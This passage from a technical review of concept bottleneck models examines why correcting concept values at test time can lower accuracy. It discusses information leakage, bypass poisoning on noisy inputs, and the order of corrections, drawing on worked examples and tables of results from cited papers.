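The late drop that Kalampalikis and colleagues saw on birds is the most likely case of real damage, since most groups would still be partly corrected at that stage. But the stochastic CBM also lost accuracy on the bird data, even though it updates the other concepts after every correction. Either its learned covariance was not good enough to restore the broken combinations, or they were not the cause.

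## The case that corrections erase leaked information or cannot replace it

Overwriting a concept score deletes any leaked information it carried. A correction can therefore leave the label predictor with less information, even when the model had already predicted the concept correctly. Laguna and colleagues suspected that leakage caused the drops in accuracy on their incomplete synthetic data.

Models with a bypass avoid this loss, but on inputs unlike the training data, the bypass may carry misleading information that corrections do not remove.

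### A worked example with four bits

Suppose that a label is 1 only if four yes-or-no facts, $c_1$, $n_1$, $c_2$ and $n_2$, are all true. Each is true half of the time, independently of the others. The data set has labels for $c_1$ and $c_2$, which serve as the concepts, but not for $n_1$ and $n_2$. The network gives each concept one of three scores:

- 0.1 if the concept is absent
- 0.6 if the concept is present but its unlabelled partner is not
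- 0.9 if both are present

The label predictor outputs 1 if both scores exceed 0.75. Without corrections, its labels are always correct. The concept predictions are also always correct, since a score is above 0.5 exactly when the concept is present.

Now a person overwrites the first score with the true value of $c_1$. The model then predicts 1 whenever $c_1$ is present and the second score is 0.9, which is wrong if $n_1$ is absent. These errors occur on one input in 16, so accuracy drops to 93.75%. If the person also overwrites the second score, the model predicts 1 whenever both concepts are present. That is a quarter of all inputs, but the label is 1 for only a quarter of those, so the model is wrong on three inputs in 16 and accuracy falls to 81.25%.

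| Concepts corrected | This model | Best label predictor for the same concept layer | Ideal classifier that also keeps the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 93.75% | 93.75% | 100% |
| Both | 81.25% | 93.75% | 100% |

The two drops in accuracy have different causes. The first correction deletes the only information about $n_1$, which no label predictor could recover. The second correction should not have lowered accuracy further. When both concepts are present, the label is 1 only one time in four, so an ideal classifier given only the true $c_1$ and $c_2$ always predicts 0 and is right 93.75% of the time. The model loses a further 12.5 points because its label predictor treats a 1 like a 0.9, as a sign that the unlabelled partner is also present. The fully corrected model therefore fails the standard of bounded intervenability.

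Accuracy can fall this way even when the corrected values are familiar and the correlations are intact. Under the percentile rule, "present" would become 0.9 and "absent" would become 0.1. Both values are common in training, in every combination, yet accuracy would still fall to 81.25%. Using 0.6 for "present" would prevent the second drop, because the model would then always output 0 after a correction, but no value could prevent the first.

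If $n_1$ and $n_2$ in the example had labels, a person could correct them later and restore the lost information. This suggests that deleting leaked information can cause a temporary drop in accuracy when the concept set is complete, but a lasting one when it is incomplete. If a loss remains after every concept in a complete set has been corrected, it must come from a label predictor that makes errors even when given the true concept values.

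### Why joint training encourages leakage

Joint training can produce such scores because they lower the label loss and raise the concept loss only a little. The usual concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value, so it is 0.41 higher for a score of 0.6 than for a score of 0.9. Leakage raises the concept loss much less when the label predictor receives raw scores. A linear label predictor can easily distinguish raw scores of 4 and 6, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998, and their concept losses differ by only 0.016.

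Experiments on CBM variants fit this reasoning. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared sequential, independent and joint CBMs, with one joint version using probabilities and another using raw scores. Before corrections, the joint raw-score model came closest to the accuracy of their own model, which has a bypass. On the incomplete bird and animal data, however, the raw-score model's accuracy fell as they corrected more concepts. They attribute its initial accuracy to leakage through the raw scores. The percentile rule, which they used for these models, may have contributed to the drop.

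### Measuring the leak

To measure leakage directly, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* withholds some known attributes from the concept set and tests how much a trained model reveals about them. For each withheld attribute $n_j$, one small network predicts it from the true concept values $c$, and another predicts it from those values plus the model's concept representation $z$. The uncertainty reduction ratio is

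$$\mathrm{URR}_j=\frac{\hat H(n_j\mid c)-\hat H(n_j\mid c,z)}{H(n_j)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the hats mark estimates from the two networks. A ratio of 0% means that the representation adds nothing to the true concepts. In the four-bit example, the ratio for $n_1$ is 50%, because the first score reveals $n_1$ when $c_1$ is present and reveals nothing about it otherwise.

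The paper uses 12 groups of bird attributes as concepts and withholds the other 15. On AwA2 it keeps 20 of 85 attributes, and on CIFAR-10 it keeps 64 of 143. It also uses two image sets of simple objects, MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the task is to name the object's shape. The withheld attributes are the object's horizontal position in MPI3D and the colours of the floor and wall in Shapes3D. Each table cell gives the average ratio for the withheld attributes, followed by label accuracy without corrections, both in per cent.

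| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 | 1.5 / 91.6 |
| Plain CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| CEM | 43.2 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 1.1 / 90.7 |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.3 / 24.2 | 21.8 / 29.7 | 18.3 / 62.3 | 3.6 / 73.5 | 1.2 / 91.8 |
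| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

The plain CBM leaks nearly as much information as the ordinary network on three of the five data sets. On the simple objects, most of its accuracy comes from leaked information. The stochastic CBM's raw scores also leak, but it passes only 0s and 1s to its label predictor. Its accuracy is 24.2% and 29.7% in two cases where the plain CBM's is almost perfect.

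The extra term in minimal CBMs, which pulls each score towards 3 or −3, is an information-bottleneck penalty. It grows with the squared distance from the target, which limits how much information a score carries about the input beyond its own concept. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. A difference of 0.1 between two groups of birds would barely increase the penalty, but the noise would hide it. A difference large enough to stand out from the noise would increase the penalty much more.

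In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2, correcting concepts in random order and starting with the least confident led to the same conclusions, including that corrections can raise a plain CBM's error. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, especially before all the concepts had been corrected. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little information, they responded almost identically.

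The leakage explanation predicts that pattern, but other results in the same paper fit it less well. Accuracy should have fallen most on the data sets of simple objects, MPI3D and Shapes3D. A fully corrected plain CBM can do no better than the true concepts allow, and the stochastic CBM's results suggest that this limit is about 24% on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D. The plain CBM should therefore lose at least 70 points. The paper instead reports that corrections made only minor differences on both data sets, because the concepts are weak predictors of the label. This explains the small changes well for models that were already near the limit, but not for the plain CBM.

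The ratio also misses some of the leakage. On Shapes3D, the minimal CBM with a weak penalty had a ratio of only 2.5% for the withheld colours, yet it predicted the shape correctly every time. Its scores must have carried information about the shape, which the ratio doesn't count. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty reduced the ratio only from 18.5% to 17.6%, so any improvement in the curve there may have come more from the better-matched correction values in minimal CBMs than from less leakage.

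### A penalty on all information about the input

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a related penalty to several existing kinds of concept model. Their training objective is to maximise

$$I(Z;C)+I(C;Y)-\beta I(X;C).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another, and $X$, $Z$, $C$ and $Y$ are the input, a hidden representation, the concepts and the label. The last term penalises all information about the input in the concept layer. Because a concept is a fact about the input, the term penalises the concept's own value along with any leakage, and training on the concept labels has to preserve that value. By contrast, the penalty in minimal CBMs applies only to information beyond the concept's value. Galliamov and colleagues test two versions, one that estimates $I(X;C)$ directly and one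 that replaces it with simpler entropy terms, both with $\beta=0.5$.

When groups of concepts were corrected in random order on the bird data and AwA2, accuracy averaged over five repetitions rose with every additional group in the models with the penalty. In the soft joint CBM, a jointly trained model with continuous scores, accuracy dipped markedly in the middle of the sequence. It did not dip in models that pass 0s and 1s, but it started lower and improved slowly over the first few corrections.

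These dips are the clearest reported case of accuracy falling and then recovering, and both data sets are concept-complete in their usual form. This fits the explanation that corrections delete information which later corrections restore. Galliamov and colleagues also measured this kind of leakage with the oracle impurity score, which indicates how much more the concept scores reveal about other concepts than the true values would. On birds, the penalty reduced the score from 4.69 to about 2.0 in the soft joint CBM. However, a dip in the middle also fits the view that true and predicted values clash, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

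Their averages over the curve provide a partial check on the shapes.

| Soft joint CBM | Accuracy without corrections | Average accuracy over the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2, no penalty | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| AwA2, entropy version | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| AwA2, direct estimate | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Birds, no penalty | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Birds, entropy version | 72.7% | 65.6% |
| Birds, direct estimate | 72.6% | 64.6% |

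The AwA2 figures match the description. Averaged over the whole curve, corrections lowered the plain model's accuracy and raised both penalised models' accuracy well above where it started. The bird figures don't match, because a curve that only rises cannot average seven or eight points below its start. The two columns may come from different models or different calculations, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the bird averages are poor evidence for a steady rise.

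It is also unclear whether the penalty worked as intended. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that the plain CBM retained less information about the input than the penalised versions did. They suggest that the plain model compresses too much and discards features useful for the task, whereas the penalised models keep more useful information and less noise. That may be right, but then the better curves did not come simply from the concept layer holding less information about the input.

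A model can also have a high leakage score and still respond well to corrections. IntCEM, the embedding model from *Learning to Receive Help* that trains on sequences of corrections, had the highest score on birds, 8.74. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nevertheless found that it performed best of the existing models when corrected on ordinary inputs. Its bypass keeps the leaked information available after a correction, and its training procedure trains the label predictor to use the corrected values. Leakage seems to be harmful when a correction removes information the label predictor relies on, or when the predictor uses the replacement incorrectly.

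### When the bypass carries bad information

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise to test images by changing up to 10% of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. After all the corrections, a plain CBM was as accurate on the noisy images as on the clean ones, as expected, but a CEM was much less accurate on the noisy ones. They call this effect leakage poisoning.

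Comparing post-hoc CBMs with and without a residual on birds, using the complete concept set, shows the effect of a bypass.

| Model | Images | No corrections | 20% of groups corrected | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | Clean | 70.97% | 80.43% | 97.27% | 97.98% |
| Plain CBM | Noisy | 14.43% | 38.26% | 96.56% | 97.98% |
| Post-hoc CBM | Clean | 69.00% | 77.00% | 84.82% | 83.51% |
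| Post-hoc CBM | Noisy | 3.76% | 15.45% | 74.47% | 83.81% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | Clean | 71.84% | 76.32% | 86.31% | 88.13% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | Noisy | 4.26% | 9.75% | 40.56% | 50.30% |

With full correction, the model was 4.6 points more accurate with the residual than without it on clean images, but 33.5 points less accurate on noisy images. The slight fall at the end of the post-hoc CBM's curve for clean images is well within the variation between its three training runs.

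Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted a CEM's concept vectors for clean and noisy bird images in two dimensions. The two sets formed separate groups and stayed apart after every concept had been corrected. Such plots can distort distances, so the accuracy results are stronger evidence.

Poisoning explains why corrections help too little on shifted inputs, but it does not by itself explain why accuracy would fall as more concepts are corrected. Even with the residual, corrections raised accuracy on noisy bird images from 4% to 50%. They supplied useful information, but the residual limited how much of it reached the final answer.

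### A gate on the bypass

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model, MixCEM, that uses its bypass only when the input looks familiar. It gives each concept a "present" and an "absent" vector that are the same for every image, $\bar c_i^{+}$ and $\bar c_i^{-}$, and adds to each a residual vector computed from the image:

$$c_i^{\pm}=\bar c_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

The gate depends on $H(\hat p_i)$, the entropy, in bits, of the predicted concept probability. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the gate blocks all of the residual. The gate lets through 53% of the residual at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99. Noisy images tend to produce less certain predictions, so less of the residual gets through. A correction then selects the "present" or "absent" vector, as in a CEM.

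Two other features help the model predict labels without the bypass. Training randomly drops residuals, and an extra loss penalises wrong labels predicted from the shared vectors alone, chosen with true concept values. This loss amounts to training on fully corrected inputs with no leakage.

MixCEM responded better to corrections than other models with a bypass in a range of tests:

- With salt-and-pepper noise on the incomplete version of AwA2, the improvement in accuracy under correction was up to about 48% over a CEM and 41% over IntCEM.
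- With images shrunk to a quarter of their size, its accuracy after full correction was up to about 20 percentage points higher than that of either model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also report advantages on blurred, rotated and rescaled images.
- In a domain-shift test, the models learned from handwritten digits and then received photographs of house numbers. Each example had 11 digits, five of which were concepts, and the task was to say whether the sum exceeded a quarter of the maximum. After full correction, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than a CEM's, 7 higher than IntCEM's and 3 higher than that of Prob-CBM.

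The large lead over the CEM in the digit test is less informative than it looks, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had trouble getting a CEM to perform well on that task. The small lead over Prob-CBM is informative because a correction in Prob-CBM replaces the concept's vector with a learned average for the true value, so the vector no longer carries any information from the image.

Among the models with strong accuracy on incomplete concept sets, only MixCEM usually met the standard of bounded intervenability on noisy inputs. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and over a small part of the CelebA curve, where its designers attribute the shortfall to unreliable concept labels. After full correction on the incomplete animal data and CelebA, it was more accurate than a classifier given only the true concepts, so it was still getting useful information from the noisy images.

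These results support the diagnosis of poisoning, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the gate, because the ablations vary the other parts of MixCEM without removing it. Reducing the weight of the extra loss made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Calibrating the concept probabilities to better reflect the model's uncertainty helped on noisy images from the incomplete bird and animal sets. This is indirect evidence for the gate, which depends on those probabilities.

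The gate can also fail in predictable ways. If the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, the gate leaves the bypass open. It can also discard useful information along with anything harmful when a concept is hard to judge in an ordinary photograph. MixCEM's designers add that if the shift makes a concept unrecognisable to people too, nobody can correct it, and some harmful information may remain.

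### Replacing the whole vector

V-CEM, the model from De Santis and colleagues, avoids poisoning in the concepts that a person corrects, because each correction replaces the image-based vector with a typical one. This works only if the typical vector is close to what the label predictor received in training, so V-CEM penalizes the distance between each image-based vector and the typical vector for that concept value. With a penalty weight of zero, V-CEM behaves like a CEM, and as the weight grows it behaves more like a plain CBM.

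De Santis and colleagues tested the models on inputs of the form

$$\tilde x=(1-\theta)\,x+\theta\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\theta$ sets its share, from 0 for the original input to 1 for pure noise. They corrected wrongly predicted concepts with increasing probability. The CEM barely responded to these corrections on noisy inputs, whereas V-CEM responded about as well as plain CBMs did. V-CEM also responded better than Prob-CBM on every data set except a collection of film reviews.

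Because CEM and V-CEM both represent concepts as vectors, the contrast suggests that the problem comes from the image-based content of those vectors rather than from the use of vectors. V-CEM's vectors were also more tightly grouped by concept value. On restaurant reviews, a cluster score with a maximum of 1 was 0.59 for V-CEM, 0.33 for the CEM and about 0.70 for the plain CBMs. But the evidence covers only random noise, and De Santis and colleagues say other shifts still need testing.

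Correcting only the wrong concepts also makes V-CEM harder to judge. Even at a correction probability of 1, every concept that the model predicted correctly keeps its image-based vector. On clean inputs, those vectors may preserve most of the leaked information, which may be why V-CEM's accuracy stayed stable on ordinary CelebA images. Overwriting all seven concepts would test more strictly whether V-CEM needs the leaked information.

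### What it costs to remove the leak

Leakage is useful when the concept set leaves out much of what the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured accuracy without corrections on clean images, with complete and incomplete concept sets.

| Model | Birds, complete | Birds, incomplete | AwA2, complete | AwA2, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.18% | 71.42% | 89.20% | 89.33% |
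| Plain CBM | 70.97% | 56.46% | 87.52% | 76.28% |
| CEM | 76.67% | 74.42% | 91.07% | 90.12% |
| MixCEM | 76.54% | 74.54% | 89.94% | 88.68% |

Withholding concepts lowered the plain CBM's accuracy by 14.5 points on birds and 11.2 on AwA2. The CEM lost only 2.3 and 1.0 points, because its bypass supplied much of the information the missing concepts would have provided. MixCEM kept most of this benefit, scoring 1.4 points lower than the CEM on incomplete AwA2 and no lower on incomplete birds.

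In the minimal CBMs, accuracy without corrections also fell as the penalty removed more leakage. The drop was about three points on CIFAR-10, four on birds and two on AwA2, but on MPI3D accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The paper argues that such a drop should not count against the model, since all the models predict concepts about equally well and the lower accuracy reflects less reliance on unlabelled information. That defence is reasonable when the purpose is a faithful explanation, but less persuasive to someone who needs the right label and will rarely have time to correct anything.

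In the four-bit example, which model is more accurate depends on how often people correct concepts. A model without leakage can always answer 0 and be right 93.75% of the time, however many concepts a person corrects. The leaky model is right every time without corrections and 81.25% of the time when a person corrects both concepts. If people correct both concepts on a share $q$ of the inputs and neither on the rest, the leaky model's accuracy is $100-18.75q$ per cent, which is higher than 93.75% when $q$ is less than a third.

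This cost need not arise when the concepts are complete. Galliamov and colleagues' penalty left the soft joint CBM's accuracy almost unchanged on AwA2 and raised it by about two points on birds. On aPY, a collection of everyday objects with labelled attributes, it raised accuracy from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. The penalised models also had a slightly different design, which may explain some of the gain.

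Leaked information can also hurt accuracy. In TravelingBirds, a version of the bird data, each species appears against one type of background in training and another in testing. On the complete version, plain CBMs and Prob-CBM were more accurate than MixCEM on the changed backgrounds before any corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because concept representations shared by all images are less able to carry information about the misleading background. On the incomplete version, where the concepts alone were not enough to identify the species, MixCEM did best, and after full correction its accuracy was more than ten points higher than IntCEM's.

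## The case that the order of correction decides the result

Correcting the same concepts in a different order can change the shape of a model's accuracy curve. In an invented example, a model has ten concepts and an accuracy of 80%. Correcting any of five helpful concepts raises accuracy by two points, and correcting any of the other five lowers it by one. If the helpful concepts are corrected first, accuracy rises to 90% and then falls to 85%, but if the other five are corrected first, it falls to 75% and then rises to 85%. Averaged over random orders, the curve is a straight line from 80% to 85%.

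On this view, some drops in accuracy are due more to a poor order of correction than to a poor model. The model with two concepts that always agree was a small example, since correcting one concept first kept the answer right and correcting the other first made it briefly wrong. Order matters more because people will rarely correct every concept, and someone with time for ten corrections reaches only the left end of the accuracy curve. Shin and colleagues put the time to label one bird concept at about 0.7 seconds, so labelling all 112 would take more than a minute per photograph.

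### Six rules for choosing a concept

Shin and colleagues compared six intervention policies. Each gives concept $i$ a score, and the person corrects the highest-scoring concepts first. In the table, $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept, $c_i$ its true value, $f_j$ the model's output for class $j$, and $\hat y$ the predicted distribution over labels. Setting concept $i$ to 0 or 1 changes that distribution to $\hat y_{i=0}$ or $\hat y_{i=1}$. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $H$ is entropy.

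| Policy | Score | Runs of the label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random number from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Most uncertain concept | $1/\lvert\hat c_i-0.5\rvert$ | 1 |
| Largest concept error | $\lvert\hat c_i-c_i\rvert$ | 1 |
| Largest contribution to the label | $\sum_j\lvert\hat c_i\,\partial f_j/\partial\hat c_i\rvert$ | 3 |
| Largest expected change in the label | $(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0},\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1},\hat y)$ | $2k+2$ |
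| Largest expected drop in label uncertainty | $H(\hat y)-(1-\hat c_i)\,H(\hat y_{i=0})-\hat c_i\,H(\hat y_{i=1})$ | $2k+2$ |

The paper prints the last score with the opposite sign, which would put the least useful concepts first, but its description in words matches the version here.

The expected-change rule scores each concept by both its uncertainty and its influence on the label. If the network gives "black wings" a probability of 0.3, the rule computes how much the label distribution would change if the wings were black and if they were not, then weights the two changes by 0.3 and 0.7. A concept scores low if its probability is already close to 0 or 1, because the likely answer would barely change the label distribution and the unlikely one has almost no weight. It also scores low if it has no effect on the label predictor's output.

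The largest-error rule needs the true value of every concept before anyone has supplied it, so nobody could use it in practice. It indicates how much a person could gain by correcting the network's largest errors first.

The last two rules need many more runs of the label predictor, 226 for the bird data. But each of those runs takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so together they take about seven milliseconds, far less than a person needs for one concept.

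### How much a good order gains

With an independent CBM on the bird data, correcting the most uncertain concepts first halved the task error after 12 corrections, while correcting concepts in random order took 43. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by more than 16 percentage points with the uncertainty-based order, compared with less than 4 with the random order.

A random order is slow because the network gets most concepts right. Koh and colleagues' models got about three attributes wrong per bird. If three of 112 concepts are wrong, a random order takes 28 corrections on average to reach the first and 85 to reach the last, and the corrections in between mostly confirm what the network predicted.

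Shin and colleagues report a more than tenfold cut in task error, which is less dramatic than it sounds because such ratios easily grow large when the error nears zero, as it does on bird images with full correction. For example, an error of 0.5% is a tenth of an error of 5%, but the accuracies differ by only 4.5 points. The saving in effort is smaller, with the number of corrections needed to halve the error falling by a factor of 3.6.

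The gains were also smaller on SkinCon, a set of 3,230 images of skin disease, where the task is to tell benign from malignant conditions using 22 concepts. The expected-change rule did best among the usable policies, but it beat a random order by less than it did on birds.

### When the ranking of policies changes

No policy was best in every setting. The uncertainty rule's advantage shrank when whole groups of bird concepts were corrected together. It needed 7 of the 28 groups to halve the error, while a random order needed 11. The contribution rule lost its advantage. Shin and colleagues score a group by averaging the scores of its concepts, and they suspect that averaging removes what made some of the individual scores useful.

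Sharing a budget across a batch of images worked better than giving every image the same number of corrections. With a shared budget, a person can make most of the corrections on difficult images and skip the easy ones. The contribution rule again gained little. The label predictor is linear, so its sensitivity to a concept is the same for every image, which gives the rule little information about which images are difficult.

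The synthetic data show how much the ranking depends on the task:

- When most concepts are absent from most examples, a few concepts determine each label, and the contribution rule finds them quickly. It became less effective as the share of absent concepts fell towards half.
- Reducing label uncertainty was worse than a random order when no two classes had similar concept values. With groups of ten similar classes, it was the best of the usable policies.
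- With very noisy inputs, the uncertainty rule fell behind other policies. The authors think this is because a poor concept predictor's uncertainty no longer indicates where its mistakes are.

The best order also depends on how the model was trained. On birds, choosing concepts to reduce label uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random for sequential and joint CBMs. Even correcting the largest error first isn't always best for a joint model, because its label predictor was never trained on true concept values and may not benefit from the correction.

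### Asking one question at a time

Shin and colleagues appear to score the concepts once per image, judging by the costs they list. A policy can instead choose the next concept after each answer. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) proposes one such policy, CooP, which scores each remaining concept by adding three weighted terms: how uncertain the network is about the concept, how much the answer should change the probability of the currently predicted label, and what the answer costs to obtain. The third term lets the policy skip an informative concept if finding its value requires an expensive test. The paper reports accuracy gains of 5–10% with only five questions.

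Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out in *Learning to Receive Help* that CooP and the expected-change rule both look for answers that will change the prediction a lot, but a large change may not be towards the correct label.

For ordinary networks, Laguna and colleagues compared a random order with the uncertainty rule on AwA2. Performance rose under both, but more steeply under the uncertainty rule, so the order affected only how fast it rose.

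Comparisons of policies can also mix the effect of the order in which concepts are corrected with the effect of the values written to them. Hoffmann and colleagues separate the policy, which sets the order, from the intervention strategy, which sets the values. They test a random policy and an uncertainty policy with each of four strategies, including the percentile rule. Without this separation, a policy may look harmful only because it starts with concepts to which the strategy writes bad values.

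Recent work judges a policy by the human effort it saves. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, select the concepts whose correction is most likely to change the prediction, and prefer this to earlier policies for that reason. In one of their benchmarks, a model checks completed Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model abstains on boards it is unsure about, and a person can verify a few selected concepts instead of the whole board. Skirzyński and colleagues define the work saved as

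$$\text{share of boards decided by the model}-\text{average share of concepts that a person checks}.$$

The order of correction can matter a great deal in this task. Once a person confirms that one rule is broken, the board is known to be invalid, so a good policy may need only one question where a random order needs many. But confirming for certain that a board is valid requires checking all 27 rules, whatever the order.

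### Training a model for the corrections it will get

A policy can also shape training. IntCEM, the model from *Learning to Receive Help*, learns a policy and a concept embedding model together. Each training step starts by correcting each group of concepts with probability 0.25. The policy $\psi$ then chooses one or more further corrections in sequence, up to a maximum that rises from two to six early in training. The model predicts the label before and after these further corrections, and both predictions count towards the label loss.

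The policy learns by imitating an oracle called Skyline, which knows the correct label $y$ and all the true concept values. If $S_{t-1}$ is the set of concepts corrected before step $t$, Skyline picks the concept that would raise the probability of the correct label most:

$$i_t^*=\arg\max_i \hat P_{S_{t-1}\cup\{i\}}(y\mid x).$$

The rollout loss penalises the policy for giving Skyline's choice a low probability, averaged over a sequence of $T$ corrections:

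$$L_{\text{roll}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\psi_t(i_t^*).$$

At test time, the policy no longer has the label and uses only the concept vectors and the list of concepts already corrected.

The results for birds and faces show the benefit of a better order separately from the benefit of different training. All figures are accuracies averaged over five training runs.

| Model and corrections | Birds, complete | Birds, incomplete | CelebA |
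|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, none | 79.00% | 75.52% | 31.04% |
| IntCEM, none | 78.03% | 74.70% | 38.09% |
| CEM, half in random order | 89.66% | 82.32% | 38.82% |
| CEM, half chosen by CooP | 93.60% | 87.17% | 46.48% |
| IntCEM, half in random order | 96.14% | 85.86% | 52.01% |
| IntCEM, half chosen by its own policy | 99.17% | 90.69% | 62.01% |
| IntCEM, half chosen by CooP | 99.27% | 91.25% | 65.47% |
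| CEM, all | 96.75% | 91.47% | 48.10% |
| IntCEM, all | 99.90% | 96.52% | 70.02% |

Halfway through the corrections, a better order and better training helped a CEM by broadly similar amounts. Switching from a random order to CooP added 3.9 to 7.7 points, and switching from a CEM to an IntCEM while keeping the random order added 3.5 to 13.2. After all the corrections, the order no longer mattered, but the IntCEM was still 3 to 22 points ahead of the CEM.

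Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say the learned policy performs at least as well as CooP and runs up to about twice as fast. It was slightly better on their digit tasks, but on CelebA it was 3.5 points worse halfway through the corrections.

The learned policy also seems less important to training than the paper suggests. An IntCEM trained on random sequences instead had an accuracy under random corrections that was within about half a point of the full model's on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, CelebA, it reached only 53.39% after full correction, against 70.02% for the full model. The heavier penalty for mistakes at the end of a sequence didn't matter much either. With the standard setting of $\gamma=1.1$, a mistake after six corrections counts only 1.8 times as much as one at the start, and results hardly changed when $\gamma$ was varied between 0.5 and 2.

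The method did not transfer well to plain CBMs, where falls in accuracy are best documented. On the incomplete birds dataset, adding the new losses to a joint CBM with raw scores improved accuracy after many corrections, but results varied widely between runs. With probabilities instead of raw scores, accuracy did not improve. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this partly to how plain CBMs handle corrections. A correction replaces a concept's score with a fixed number, which blocks the training signal from the label loss, so the concept predictor learns nothing from that correction. In an embedding model, the signal still reaches the network that produced the chosen vector.

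#### Deliberately wrong values

A model that responds strongly to true values may respond just as strongly to false ones. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intervened on images of birds and faces, setting each selected concept to the opposite of its true value. IntCEM's accuracy dropped drastically after only a handful of these wrong interventions, and dropped further when its own policy chose the concepts. A good policy would be expected to have this effect, because it picks the concepts that most influence the answer. In earlier tests, a few wrong interventions had reduced CEMs' accuracy less. IntCEM trains only on true corrections, so its training gives it no incentive to discount false ones.

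*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different method. It scores models on how well their internal features align with their concepts and how concentrated the evidence for each concept is. Models with higher scores gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones. The paper presents the scores as a measure of responsiveness, not as a direct measure of leakage.

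### Every order ends at the same point

Order cannot affect the last point of the curve if corrections simply overwrite values. After a person has corrected the set $S$, the concept layer holds

$$\tilde c_i=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{if } i\in S,\\ \hat c_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the sequence in which the corrections arrived appears nowhere in it. A policy affects accuracy only through the set it has reached after a given number of corrections. With 28 groups of bird concepts, there are 28 possible sets after one correction and about 40 million after 14, but only one after 28. Policies can therefore differ most around the middle of the curve and not at all at its ends.

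The argument also covers CEMs, where a correction selects a vector that depends only on the image. It holds for stochastic CBMs and concept realignment too. Both change the uncorrected concepts as corrections are made, but after full correction only the person's values remain.

One CEM from *Learning to Receive Help* shows both how much the order of correction can matter and the limit of its effect. The model takes twelve handwritten digits as input, eight of which have concept labels, and predicts whether their sum is at least 30. The figures are AUROC percentages.

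| Policy | None | 25% corrected | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.61 | 88.22 | 89.13 | 90.35 | 91.53 |
| Most uncertain concept | 86.61 | 88.53 | 89.97 | 91.06 | 91.53 |
| CooP | 86.61 | 87.63 | 88.89 | 90.83 | 91.53 |
| Skyline | 86.61 | 95.06 | 96.17 | 95.81 | 91.53 |

Every row uses the same model and true values, yet three curves rise throughout, while Skyline's rises by nearly ten points and then loses almost half of that gain. The loss comes from the order of the corrections, not from a fault in the last few. Skyline uses the correct answer to choose which digits to correct, so it starts with those that push the prediction towards that answer and leaves those that push it away until the end. The proof that an ideal classifier never loses accuracy does not cover such a policy, because it assumes that each choice depends only on the input and the values already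 revealed.

Skyline is an extreme case. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tabulate results for five tasks. Under every policy that does not use the label, the accuracy or AUROC of both CEM and IntCEM rose at each reported step. For these models, an unlucky but realistic order changed how fast performance rose but did not make it fall.

#### Edited activations

Repeated edits to an ordinary network's activations can produce different final activations, depending on how the procedure chains them. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, both starting at 0. A probe reads the first concept as $z_1$ and the second as $z_1+z_2$, and a person wants both readings to be 1. Each edit makes the smallest change that sets one concept's reading to 1.

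Editing the first concept moves the activations to (1, 0). The second reading is then already 1, so editing the second concept changes nothing. Editing the second concept first moves the activations to (0.5, 0.5), and editing the first concept then moves them to (1, 0.5). The second reading is now 1.5, so the later edit has partly undone the earlier one. The two orders end at different activations and may lead to different labels.

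The order of correction decides the result when each edit starts from the result of the last one and changing one concept also changes the reading of another. If the probe's directions are at right angles to each other, exact edits of this kind end at the same point in either order.

Laguna and colleagues avoid the problem by starting every search from the original activations and giving it the whole list of wanted concept values, so the order of the corrections doesn't change what the search has to solve. The result may still vary if the search stops early or has several equally good solutions, but the order would not be the cause. The flat curves for their untuned networks on chest X-rays, and the poor results of their post-hoc CBMs after full correction, therefore need another explanation.

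### Falls that a different order did not prevent

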